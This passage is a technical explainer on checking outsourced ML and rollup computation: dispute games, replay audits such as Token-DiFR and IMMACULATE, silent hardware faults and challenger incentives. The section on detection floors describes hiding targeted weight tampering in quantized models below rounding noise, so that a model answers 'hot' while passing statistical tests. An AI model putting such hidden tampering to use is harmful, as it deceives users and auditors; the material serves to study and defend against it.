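- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the referee rejects with high probability, whatever the provider does.

The protocol guarantees nothing for errors between Δ₀ and Δ. This gap exists because errors can shrink by chance. At one point in each layer, the referee combines two of the provider's values using a random multiplier, and there is up to about a 10% chance that the combined error is at most a tenth of the larger original error. Das and colleagues therefore start at the input, where the referee can check the claim directly, and work backwards to the output. At each stage, they calculate how large an error must be so that it will probably still be too large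 to pass at the next one. The increases required at each stage multiply to produce the gap between Δ₀ and Δ.

The logarithm of this gap, log₂(Δ/Δ₀), grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and it is already large for a single dot product. Bitan and colleagues consider the dot product of two lists of about a billion (2³⁰) numbers. For the referee to catch a false result at least half the time, the error in the result has to be 2¹¹¹ times as large as the error the referee allows in its checks. To reduce the chance of missing it to one in a billion, the factor has to be 2²²⁷.

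If the client wants the total to be correct to within 10⁻⁶, a factor of 2¹¹¹ means the checks must be accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 binary digits, so a provider can't meet this standard with the results of an ordinary run on a graphics processor. It would have to repeat the calculation with much longer numbers. Bitan and colleagues point out that 111 more binary digits fit into two additional 64-bit words, but graphics processors have no fast circuits for numbers of that length.

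Das and colleagues' protocol also works only on circuits of additions and multiplications, so a neural network's exponentials and comparisons would need approximations. For now, the protocol is a theoretical result, not a practical alternative to TAO. Its advantage is that it limits the error of the final output, whereas TAO's checks limit only the error of each operator. It also compares the output with the exact mathematical result instead of another machine's rounded one, so the referee doesn't need to know which chips or software the provider used.

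## Telling rounding, faults and deliberate deviation apart

A dispute game can end with a single operator, inputs that both parties accept and an output that the referee rejects. The referee then knows which result is wrong, but not why. The client will want to know, because a provider with a defective chip needs a repair, while a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model can't be trusted with the next job. The likely causes tend to leave different marks on the output:

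| Cause | Typical mark on the operator's output |
|---|---|
| Rounding under a permitted configuration | Tiny differences in most elements |
| A misreported configuration, such as the wrong batch size | Tiny differences that vanish when someone replays the true configuration |
| A software bug | The same error on every machine with that software |
| A hardware fault | Errors on one device, often in few elements and not in every run |
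| A substituted or compressed model | Larger differences in nearly all elements |
| Targeted tampering | Anything the tamperer chooses |

Because a tamperer can imitate the other causes, a wrong output never excludes tampering by itself.

### Six tests and one example

The tests below start with those that use data the parties have already committed to and end with those that need the provider's help or a long record. Suppose provider A and challenger B disagree about a matrix multiplication with 768 × 2,048 outputs, each a sum of 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic. A declared that it used an A100 GPU, a particular software version and a batch size of 12.

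1. The referee checks the graph and the weights. A's record lists the right operator and settings, and the hash of the weights matches the client's model. This rules out an openly different model, but A could have listed the right hash and computed with a compressed copy.
2. The referee replays the declared configuration twice. The two replays agree bit for bit, so the order of addition doesn't seem to be random. They match A's output at 1,572,768 elements and differ from it at 96. This rules out rounding under the declared configuration. It also rules out a compressed model, which would have changed nearly every element.
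3. The referee tries the other permitted configurations. None of them produces A's 96 values, so A didn't simply report the wrong entry from the client's list.
4. The referee compares the differences with the rounding bounds. For sums of this length whose terms have absolute values adding up to 1,000, two honest results can be at most about 0.48 apart. A's values are off by up to 3.1. No order of addition can explain that, so the referee can also rule out an unlisted configuration that uses 32-bit arithmetic.
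5. A repeats the operator on its other A100s, and all of them give the referee's result. A bug in A's software is now unlikely. On the original device, 3 runs out of 1,000 give wrong values in the same places, which points to a hardware fault.
6. The referee looks through A's other disputes. Nine in the past three months involved this device and four different customers, and none involved any other device.

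A fault is now by far the best explanation. If this were tampering, A would have had to arrange wrong values on one device for customers who have nothing in common.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a fault of this kind that occurred at ByteDance. A 768 × 2,048 output had errors only at regular intervals, mostly in runs of four neighbouring elements. They traced the errors to the matrix circuits of one execution unit on the chip. The ordinary circuits in that unit produced correct results from the same inputs.

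If the replay in test 2 had matched A's whole output, it would have cleared A, and B's different result would probably have come from B's own configuration. A match wouldn't rule out a bug in the software, which the client would need an independent implementation to find.

In test 3, the referee should also try configurations that the client forbids, such as an 8-bit copy of the weights. If such a copy reproduced 1.5 million elements bit for bit, chance could not explain the match. Cankaya found that the number format affects the results most, followed by the attention algorithm, the type of chip, and then factors such as batch size, so the size of a difference suggests which of these to check first. A misreported batch size may be a mistake, but it can also hide extra work that the provider should have declared.

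### When a tiny difference changes a choice

An auditor who has only a provider's text can't start from a single operator with agreed inputs. Comparing two texts doesn't work either, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token a language model picks, and the texts then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always took the highest-scoring token.

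Suppose the provider's machine scores "red" at 7.3041 and "blue" at 7.3038, while the auditor's scores them at 7.3039 and 7.3040. The provider continues with "red" and the auditor with "blue", so the rest of their answers can't be compared.

The auditor can avoid this by feeding the provider's text into the model instead of generating its own answer. At each position, it checks which token it would have chosen after the same preceding tokens, so a different choice affects only that position. This is also faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

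If the provider picks tokens at random, the auditor also needs the provider's seed. A common sampling method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor and provider use the same seed, their choices can differ only if the scores differ.

Many large models make a second kind of discrete choice. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training such models, gives the example of a router that picks experts 2 and 7 in one program but experts 2 and 8 in another with the same weights. The token then passes through a different expert, so the outputs can differ by much more than rounding alone would cause.

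*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two programs running a model with 24 mixture-of-experts layers. On average, the programs picked different experts in 3.69 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8.0% of tokens. The typical difference in scores was 90% larger for tokens with at least seven disagreements than for tokens with none. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), disagreements are much more common for tokens in mathematical calculations. A threshold that suits ordinary conversation may therefore raise false alarms on mathematics.

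The remedy, as with tokens, is for the provider to record which experts it used and for the auditor's model to use the same ones. With four experts per layer and four bytes per entry, the record for a 24-layer model takes 384 bytes per token, or 3.8 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer.

A dishonest provider could put choices in this record that its model never made, so the auditor also has to check that each recorded choice was at least close to the best one by the auditor's own calculation.

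### Scoring a provider's tokens

Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR on this kind of replay. At each position, the auditor computes

score = (its total for the token it would have chosen) − (its total for the provider's token)

where a total is the model's score plus the shared random number. The result is zero if both chose the same token. In the example with "red" and "blue", it would be 0.0001. The auditor caps very large values, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs. Over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the auditor's choice exactly, so most positions contribute nothing.

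The team tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they collected answers to 2,000 prompts, or roughly a million tokens, in each of nine configurations. The honest configurations differed in the type of chip, the number of processors and the software. The dishonest ones included a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, attention data compressed to 8 bits, a wrong seed, and a temperature (how randomly tokens are chosen) of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

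The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three to check. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation, counting only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches:

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
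| Attention data compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The test missed the change in temperature because the honest group contained different types of chip, whose scores vary more than those of a single type. When the auditor used the same chip, software and layout as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation on every model.

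One honest configuration, Qwen3-30B-A3B running on HuggingFace software, had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 4-bit model's 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group and say it is up to the user whether to accept such differences. Whether the same behaviour counts as rounding or as a deviation therefore depends on what the client permits.

A simpler test measures how surprising the provider's tokens are on average, and it doesn't need the seed. But Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average looked right. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the seed fixes nearly every token and leaves the provider little to adjust.

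With a second method, Activation-DiFR, the auditor needs much less text, but the provider must also send a short fingerprint of the model's internal values. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit compression. However, the method doesn't check how the provider chose its tokens, so the provider could write any text and then compute a valid fingerprint for it.

### Auditing a secret model

Both versions of DiFR require the auditor to have the model's weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit for companies that keep theirs secret:

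1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, it records the scores behind each choice of token or expert, and sends a commitment to this record along with the answer.
3. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after the answer has arrived.
4. The provider recomputes the answer with the full-precision model, following the recorded choices. It then proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.

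Keeping the records slows the service by at most 1%. Producing the proof in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, but the provider has to do this only for the few requests the auditor sent.

Guo and colleagues convert the two sets of scores into probabilities and measure the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of choices in honest 16-bit runs, at 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit numbers, and at 11% when the provider substituted a model with 8 billion parameters. The audit flags a request if the distance exceeds a threshold at too many of its choices.

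Guo and colleagues tested four models on 1,500 requests. The audit flagged 42% to 99% of requests that a smaller model had answered, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered with 8-bit numbers. It flagged no honest requests. They estimated that it would flag fewer than one in 100,000 honest requests, based on a curve fitted to the most extreme honest results. This is an extrapolation, as 1,500 requests are far too few to measure such a low rate.

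Thousands of audited requests therefore give strong evidence about the use of 8-bit numbers, even though a single request gives little. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 requests a day and raises an alarm on any day it flags more than three. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit flags 1% of those, the auditor will flag an average of three requests a day and raise an alarm on about 35% of days. The chance of a month without an alarm is about two in a million. An honest provider, with one false flag per 100,000 requests, would trigger an alarm on fewer than one day in ten million.

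Auditing works against a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat often for the savings to matter. A provider that tampers with one answer to one customer would almost certainly escape detection, because the auditor would have to send that same request. A dispute game is more likely to catch this, if the customer has a reason to start one.

### How much tampering rounding can hide

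An audit that accepts rounding differences can miss tampering that looks no larger than rounding. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this *detection floor* for the compressed models that people download to run on their own computers. Someone other than the original developer usually compresses the model and could change some weights. A user can repeat the compression to check, but may get a different file even if nobody tampered with the model, because some processors merge multiplications with additions, which changes the rounding.

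In one comparison of untampered files for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Deliberately moving a 4-bit weight to the next possible value typically changes it by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. An auditor who knew which two software builds had produced the files could reliably detect tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights. If the auditor had to allow for five pairs of builds, the smallest share that could be reliably detected rose to about 0.2%, so a tamperer could change up to two million of this model's weights unnoticed.

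These figures are for changes in random places, and a tamperer who chooses the places can have a larger effect with less change. Liu and Tsai changed only the weights that represent a single word and kept every change below 0.1. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical tests detected it.

Each additional configuration a client permits can raise the floor. This is why Token-DiFR detected the change in temperature on matching chips but not on a mixture of them. A client that wants a lower floor has to permit fewer configurations or remove the differences between them. Liu and Tsai removed them with one compiler setting, which made both types of computer they tested produce identical files in all four formats they compared, with no measurable loss of quality. A change to even one weight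 then shows up as a different file hash.

Users can rarely rely on this yet. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded the software build needed to repeat the compression exactly.

### Chips that miscalculate without warning

*Silent data corruption* occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without any error signal. Large cloud companies find that roughly one chip in a thousand has defects that cause it, according to *ITHICA* (2026). Most of these chips rarely produce wrong results, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for months. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 processors. In its *Gemini* (2023) report, Google expected an incident every week or two.

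In the largest recent study, Lei and colleagues monitored training at ByteDance for 35 million processor-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty graphics processors. That is a similar rate, about one incident every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 processors. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, and the other 15 corrupted the training without setting off any other alarm.

A silent hardware fault looks like cheating to a referee. The inputs are correct, the output is wrong, and every other machine disagrees with it. The provider often can't prove that it didn't cheat. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) studied 23 defective processors from ByteDance's clusters. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal, and standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of defective processors. Testing new chips more thoroughly wouldn't solve the problem, because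 about 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation.

Repeating the computation on the suspect chip may not reveal a fault. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some chips went wrong every time and others only once in 100 million replays. If a fault appears in a fraction p of replays, about 3/p replays give a 95% chance of seeing it. For the rarest faults, that is 300 million replays, or three and a half days at one millisecond each. In the worked example, the referee would have learned very little from 1,000 clean runs on the original device.

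Faults can also disappear for a while. After Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty processor, it passed every standard test, but the same fault returned a month later.

The errors from defective processors vary greatly in size. One processor was typically off by less than 0.001 in a matrix multiplication, which a tolerant referee might accept as rounding. Lei and colleagues saw another processor return infinity, a value near zero, or a large number with the wrong sign when the correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰. Comparing results with the rounding bounds detects only the large errors.

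Companies look for these faults with methods that resemble a dispute game. Zheng, Wang and colleagues split a cluster into two halves, give both the same data and compare hashes at the boundaries between groups of layers. Once they find a group whose results differ, they compare it layer by layer with a healthy group until they reach the first tensor that doesn't match. This has cut the time to find a faulty processor from days to under an hour. It requires bitwise reproducible training, which slowed their runs by less than 0.01%.

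Google immediately repeats training steps that look suspicious. According to its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, about 0.25% of steps were repeated for this reason, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The other 94% of the alarms had another cause.

Software bugs and hardware faults are also easy to confuse. At ByteDance, a faulty chip once miscounted some tokens, and the program crashed later at a line of code that was correct. Engineers can spend weeks after such a crash searching for a bug that doesn't exist. In the opposite case, a detector used by Lei and colleagues reported what looked like a hardware fault, but the cause was a bug that made the training software write to the wrong part of memory.

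These faults can also cause false flags in audits such as Guo and colleagues'. Their estimate of one false flag per 100,000 requests comes from machines that presumably worked properly. If one chip in a thousand is defective and even a few of those make frequent errors, an honest provider could get more false flags from defective chips than from rounding.

### From a wrong step to a guilty provider

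The six tests can establish that a step is wrong and rule out some causes, but not that anyone intended the error. For example, the same compressed weights may come from a plan to save money or from an engineer who loaded the wrong file.

Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem in November 2025, when they tested five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Three of them, Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed noticeably from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with older default instructions, which probably explains much of their difference, but a suspicious client might have accused all three of running a degraded model.

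Cankaya argues that a provider that reports its full configuration loses plausible deniability about its numbers. This is right for rounding, since the replay either matches or it doesn't. But the provider can still blame a fault or a bug, and the high rate of silent errors makes that excuse believable. A dishonest provider could keep a defective chip to blame. It could also disguise tampering as a single flipped bit, since Lei and colleagues found a real memory fault that flipped one bit and got past the memory's error correction. Clients can make such excuses harder by requiring every commitment to name the device and requiring the provider to keep any suspect device available for testing.

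Repeated errors are better evidence of deliberate deviation than a single error. Suppose a provider loses 12 disputes, all over work for one customer who accounts for 20% of its business. If errors struck at random, the chance of this would be 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. That rules out random faults across the provider's machines, but not every innocent explanation. The customer's jobs may all run on the same defective machine, or the customer may be the only one using a feature with a bug. To check for these causes, the referee needs the device and software records for all 12 cases. If the errors occurred on many devices and several software versions, and all of them saved the provider money, an innocent explanation is hard to believe.

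Another reply is that the referee doesn't need to know the intent. Under *strict liability*, the provider is responsible for a wrong result whatever caused it. The Verde protocol already works this way, because its referee only decides which output is wrong. There is a good case for this rule, since the client suffers the same harm either way and the provider is in the best position to prevent faults. Lei and colleagues' detector slowed training by only 0.86%, so a provider that would have to pay for undetected errors has good reason to install one.

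The drawback of strict liability is that honest providers will sometimes lose. A three-month training run on 10,000 processors would have about 11 silent errors at a rate of one every eight days, and an honest provider might not catch them all before it commits to its results. Strict liability is therefore reasonable only if an honest provider can survive the penalty for an occasional mistake.

A client can combine the two replies by treating the first error as a fault to repair and later ones more severely. After losing a dispute, the provider has to identify the cause and remove the device or fix the software. If the same device then repeats the error, the provider is at least negligent, whatever it intended the first time. To show fraud, the client would still need evidence from outside the computation, such as a code change that switches to a cheaper model when the provider thinks nobody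 is checking.

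## Deadlines, stakes and many challengers

An honest party with the right answer can still lose a dispute if an attacker blocks its messages or outspends it. If no honest party is checking, a false result goes unchallenged. Most work on these problems comes from rollups, where one false result could let an attacker withdraw billions of dollars.

### Clocks

A referee that gets no reply can't tell whether the player has crashed, is stalling because its next move would expose a lie, or is being kept from posting messages to the blockchain by an attacker. A silent party must still lose, because otherwise liars could stall forever. The deadline therefore has to be long enough for an honest party to meet it even under attack.

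The major rollups on Ethereum set their challenge windows to about a week, to match the time a censorship attack is expected to last at most. Participants in Ethereum lock up deposits for the right to approve blocks, and an attacker with a large enough share of these deposits can keep any transaction out. Berger and colleagues explain that the Ethereum community expects to end such an attack within seven days by agreeing to continue on a version of the chain that excludes the attacker.

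Giving a player a week for every move would be too slow, since a game of 40 moves could last 40 weeks. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arbitrum's original game instead gave each side one clock for all its moves, as Optimism's does. Each clock held a week plus the few hours that an undisturbed player needs, so the honest party could still finish if an attacker blocked it for a total of a week, whether all at once or an hour at a time. A game took at most about two weeks, if both clocks ran down.

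A client that referees its own dispute avoids the problem of blocked transactions, but a dispute over training still needs long deadlines. In the earlier example of a Verde dispute over 8,000 training steps, each provider has to repeat 400 steps, or 5% of the run, before it can send its second list of hashes. If the run took three months, repeating those steps takes four and a half days on the same cluster, which the provider may have rented to someone else by then.

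### Paying to keep a message out

An attacker who doesn't control the whole network can still silence an opponent by paying the next block's builder to leave the opponent's message out. Berger and colleagues model this as a series of auctions in which the defender needs to get a message into N of the T blocks in a window. For each block, the defender offers the builder a fee. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the message out. Only the winner of each auction pays.

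If the defender has a budget of D, its best plan is to offer D/N every time. The attacker can afford to let N − 1 messages through, but it has to buy all the remaining blocks. With a budget of A, it therefore wins exactly when

A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N

A week on Ethereum has about 50,000 blocks, and an honest player on Arbitrum needs at most about 60 messages, so the attacker has to outspend the defender by a factor of 832. An attacker who could steal $10 billion by winning might be willing to spend up to that much, so the defender needs about $12 million to be safe.

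Some features of Ethereum help the defender. About 2% of builders ignore side payments and include the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a message out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block at the same price, which costs about 60 times the defender's fee. This reduces the defender's required budget to $5.6 million. Berger and colleagues also analyse a proposal to let a committee of around 20 members add transactions to each block. The attacker would have to pay every member, so the defender would need less than $1 million.

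By the same formula, the defender would need $84 million if the window were shortened to one day, or 7,200 blocks. Sending fewer messages helps as much as lengthening the window. A challenger who can settle the dispute with a single succinct proof, as on Base, would need only about $200,000 under the same assumptions.

The model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises steeply when blocks stay full, and it covers only one dispute at a time. An attacker that opens several disputes at once forces the defender to send more messages.

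### One attacker with many identities

If anyone can join a dispute, one attacker can join many times under false identities, called *Sybils*. If the honest party faces them one at a time, each game can take two weeks, and facing them all at once can exhaust its money and computing power.

Arbitrum's original system let each participant play only one game at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with N identities could have exploited this limit. One identity posts a false result, and the others back the correct one. The attacker arranges for the first identity to play the others before it plays anyone else, and the others lose as slowly as they can. This delays the decision by about 2N challenge periods, so ten identities could freeze withdrawals for 20 weeks at the price of ten deposits. Arbitrum restricted participation to an approved list because of this risk.

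The accomplices can lose because backing the correct final state commits them only to that state, so they can still lie about the midpoint. Nehab and Teixeira's 2022 tournament had already prevented this, because its players commit to the complete trace at the start and have to prove that every later move matches it. A given program and input have only one correct trace, so the correct claim has only one possible defence at each point, and it doesn't matter who sends it. Strangers can defend the claim together without trusting each other, and they need only one deposit between them. An accomplice who joins them can refuse to move but is unable to make a false move.

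BoLD, which Arbitrum now uses, builds on this and replaces one-on-one games with a protocol that lets the honest side answer every false claim at the same time. Each claim about a stretch of the trace has a timer, which runs only while nobody has posted a rival claim about the same stretch. When someone splits a claim in half, each half gets its own timer. A claim's total is its own time plus the smaller of its two halves' totals, and an original claim wins once its total passes the length of the challenge period. The honest side can always stop a false claim's timer by posting the correct rival. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the correct claim wins within two challenge periods, however many identities the attacker has.

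The drawback is that the honest side has to respond to each false claim, so its costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. For very long traces, BoLD first compares widely spaced states, as the 2022 tournament does, and then closer ones. It has three levels of comparison, and players have to post new deposits at each. According to Alvarez and colleagues, realistic deposit sizes can force the attacker to spend ten times as much as the honest side.

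Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, accept a longer delay in return for a much cheaper defence. Dave divides the claims into groups of up to four, and each claim plays the others in its group simultaneously, so the honest side never plays more than three games at once. A round lasts 18 hours, which gives each player eight hours more than its moves should take.

An attacker could block an honest player for eight hours, so Dave gives a claim that loses its group a mark and eliminates it only after 21 marks. Forcing that many losses on the honest claim would use up the attacker's entire week of blocking, eight hours at a time. Dave also groups claims with similar numbers of marks, because otherwise the attacker could match its own identities against each other and let half of them lose to keep the other half free of marks.

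Dave needs only one level because its steps are much larger than a single instruction, so players can hash the state after every step without slowing down too much. The referee checks a succinct proof of the disputed step instead of recomputing it.

The table compares these systems. Most figures are for an attacker that loses 3 million ether, which in Dave would pay for a million identities. The honest side's costs include its deposit, and it gets most of the money back after winning.

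| System | Delay | Honest side's cost | Attacker's cost | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's original system | About 2N weeks | One deposit per honest player, plus N games | N deposits | Alvarez and colleagues |
| 2022 tournament, one level | 22 weeks | 2 ether | 3 million ether | Nehab and colleagues |
| Dave | 5 weeks | 10 ether | 3 million ether | Nehab and colleagues |
| BoLD, one level | 1 week | 4,000 ether | 3 million ether | Nehab and colleagues |
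| BoLD, three levels | 1 week | 465,139 ether | 3 million ether | Nehab and colleagues |
| BoLD, with suitable deposits | 1–2 weeks | A tenth of the attacker's | Any amount | Alvarez and colleagues |

Each team's figures favour its own system. Nehab and colleagues work on Cartesi, a rival of Arbitrum, and Alvarez and colleagues work for Arbitrum's developer. Dave's five-week figure assumes that the attacker doesn't block messages. If the attacker uses its full week of blocking, a dispute with a million identities takes just over seven weeks. Even 16 identities can cause a delay of three weeks, or five with blocking.

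Alvarez and colleagues object that delaying a tournament is too cheap. They calculate that an attacker could hold up a two-level version of the 2022 tournament for 16 weeks with fewer than 80 deposits. Dave fixes much of this, but users would still have to wait weeks for their money. Nehab and colleagues reply that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's funds could defeat BoLD and take everything in the rollup. They say the honest side would need even more in Optimism's game, 51% of whatever the attacker is willing to lose. A delay of a few weeks seems much less bad than losing all the money, so Dave has the better worst case. BoLD is better if the honest side includes institutions that can raise large sums within days.

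A third approach uses the attacker's losses to fund the defence. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the honest party's winnings from one round cover its deposits and fees in the next, so it can play about twice as many games in each round as in the one before. The number of rounds therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of challengers.

A client that hires two or three companies by name has none of these problems, because it decides who takes part.

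### Challengers who win and earn nothing

Dispute games usually pay the winner out of the loser's deposit. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how a provider that posts a false result can keep most of this money from honest challengers.

In Lee's model, the provider puts down a deposit D for its result and a smaller deposit for the dispute. A challenger who wins gets the smaller deposit and a share α of D. In most rollups α is close to 1, though Arbitrum guarantees only 1%.

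The provider's simplest trick is to keep its own challenger account. When an honest challenger objects, the provider also objects from that account and makes sure to lose that dispute first. It then collects the reward itself and loses only (1 − α)D. If α = 1, cheating costs it only fees.

A provider without such an account can hold an auction. It promises that the highest bidder will win the dispute first, and puts up a deposit to back the promise. A challenger who doesn't win the dispute first gets nothing, so the bidders offer nearly the full reward. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and the provider's expected loss is

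(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1)

where n is the number of bidders and μ is the range of values they place on the reward. With α = 1, nine bidders and a range of 1 ether, the provider loses 0.2 ether however large its deposit was. More challengers and higher rewards should deter cheating, but here they make it cheaper.

These tricks don't get the false result accepted, but they let the provider try repeatedly at little cost. Honest challengers pay to check and earn almost nothing, so they may eventually stop checking.

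Lee suggests holding the reward until every challenge to the result is over and then paying it by a fixed rule, such as to whoever objected first. Under that rule, someone who watches pending transactions can copy a challenge and pay to have the copy processed first. Lee also suggests that challengers commit to a hash of their decision and reveal it later, so that nobody can react to a challenge in time. This requires extra transactions, and sending a commitment may itself reveal the challenger.

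The formula points to a simpler remedy, destroying part of the deposit. If half is destroyed, the provider loses at least that half whatever it does. But this also halves the reward for honest challengers, who may already earn too little to bother.

### The verifier's dilemma

A dispute game that deters all cheating gives challengers nothing to find. Suppose a check costs c, the reward for finding a false result is r, and a fraction p of results are false. Checking pays only if

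p × r > c

If a check costs $1 and the reward for catching a false result is $1,000, checking is profitable only if more than one result in 1,000 is false. When providers are honest, no results are false, so a challenger loses $1 on every check and does better to stop. If all challengers stop for this reason, providers can cheat safely. This is the *verifier's dilemma*. Having more challengers makes it worse, because another challenger may claim the reward first and because each can hope that somebody else is checking. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that even a cheap check costs more than assuming someone else has done it.

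In theory, the two sides could reach a balance in which providers cheat occasionally and challengers check just often enough. That is unacceptable for a rollup, which might lose all its funds to a single false result. In practice, exchanges and other companies with a lot of money in a rollup have their own reasons to check, which probably protects large rollups more than the rewards do. But it doesn't help a small rollup, or a client whose fine-tuning job nobody else has a reason to check.

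### Deliberate errors and attention tests

Truebit's original design addresses the dilemma by occasionally requiring a provider to post a wrong result, so that there are always errors to find. A challenger who reports one wins a jackpot. When an error is required depends on a secret random number, which the provider has committed to in advance, and on later data from the blockchain. Challengers can't tell a required error from a correct result without checking. After a challenge, the provider reveals its secret number to prove that the error was required, so it keeps its deposit.

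If one task in 1,000 has a required error and a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be over $1,000. The client therefore pays an average of about $1 per task, roughly the cost of checking every task once.

The jackpot also has to discourage challengers from claiming it under several names. If k challengers report the same error, Truebit pays each of them J/2^(k−1), where J is the full jackpot. A lone challenger gets J in total whether it reports under one name or two, and only 3J/4 if it uses three. The rule also reduces the payout to honest challengers, since three separate ones would get only J/4 each. The provider knows when an error is coming, so it could also tip off an accomplice.

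An *attention test* penalizes challengers who don't check results instead of rewarding those who do. Lee (2025) designed a version for rollups in *Looking for Attention*. Challengers register and put down a deposit. Each time a provider posts the root of a new state, the contract may pick a registered challenger at random and require them to submit the two hashes directly below the root in the Merkle tree. A challenger who has recomputed the state already has these hashes. The contract hashes the two together and compares the result with the root. A challenger who doesn't answer in time loses money, and one whose hashes produce a different root starts a dispute.

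With N challengers and a probability π that a new root triggers a test, each challenger faces a test with probability π/N. Checking is worthwhile if it costs no more than the expected penalty:

c ≤ (π/N) × penalty

Lee estimates that a challenger's computer costs $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute interval between roots. With ten challengers and a penalty of $498, the contract has to run a test for only 0.28% of roots, or about one every two and a half days. Each challenger would face one about every 25 days. (The paper says 74.7 days, but that corresponds to a cost of $200 a month.)

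A provider might be able to manipulate the contract's random choice to avoid a test whenever it cheats. Lee points out that this wouldn't help the provider, because the challengers are already checking everything, since a test could come at another time.

A more serious weakness is that the test shows only that a challenger has the right hashes. Ten challengers could all buy the hashes from one company that computes them and pass every test, but the rollup would then depend on that company. A lazy challenger could also wait for a test before computing the state, unless the time limit is very short.

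### Random audits and the size of the penalty

A client can also check a random sample of results itself, or pay someone to do it. The penalty for cheating must then be large enough to make up for the results it doesn't check. Yao and colleagues work out this penalty for TAO, where checks tolerate rounding and an honest provider might therefore be convicted.

Let s be what a provider saves by cheating on a job, d the probability that cheating leads to a conviction, and f the probability that an honest run does. P is the penalty. Compared with an honest provider, a cheat gains s but pays an extra (d − f)P on average. Honesty is the better choice if

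P > s/(d − f)

Suppose cheating saves a provider $1, and the client checks 5% of results and catches 99.9% of the cheats among them, so d is 4.995%. If the client never penalizes an honest provider, the penalty has to be about $20 to deter cheating. If 1% of honest runs also end in a penalty, it has to be about $25.

The harm to honest providers is greater than the change from $20 to $25 suggests. They now lose an average of 25 cents per run on a job where cheating would save them only a dollar, and they will raise their prices or leave. If f is as large as d, no penalty works, because raising it hurts honest providers as much as dishonest ones. A 1% rate of false alarms is probably pessimistic for TAO, whose measured thresholds produced none in its tests.

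The value of s also depends on why the provider cheats. A dollar may be right for a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model. But if someone will pay the provider $10,000 to change a particular answer, the penalty has to be over $200,000. For jobs like that, checking every result is better.

### Rational providers and collusion

In Kong and colleagues' Minimal Refereed Mechanism, a client hires two providers, who are each assumed to want to earn as much as possible. The client pays them if their reports match and starts a dispute game if they don't. The mechanism requires no audits and doesn't rely on anyone being honest.

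A simplified version shows why both providers run the program. Say that running it costs $5. Each provider gets $10 if the reports match. In a dispute, the winner gets $18 and the loser pays $8. This table shows one provider's profit:

| | Partner runs the program | Partner sends an agreed fake |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | $5 | $13 |
| Send the agreed fake | −$8 | $10 |

Each provider does better by running the program, whatever the other does, so both run it, their reports match, and the referee never has to act. The loser's payment also prevents the providers from staging a dispute to collect the $18, because a dispute would earn them only $10 together, instead of the $20 they get for matching reports.

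But if the providers trust each other, they can both send the fake and earn $10 each instead of $5. They can also sign a contract of their own that removes the temptation to betray each other. If each puts down a $10 deposit that goes to the partner in case of betrayal, a traitor's profit falls from $13 to $3. The client can raise the reward for betrayal, but the providers can raise their deposits by the same amount. A smart contract can enforce the deal if the outcome of the dispute is public.

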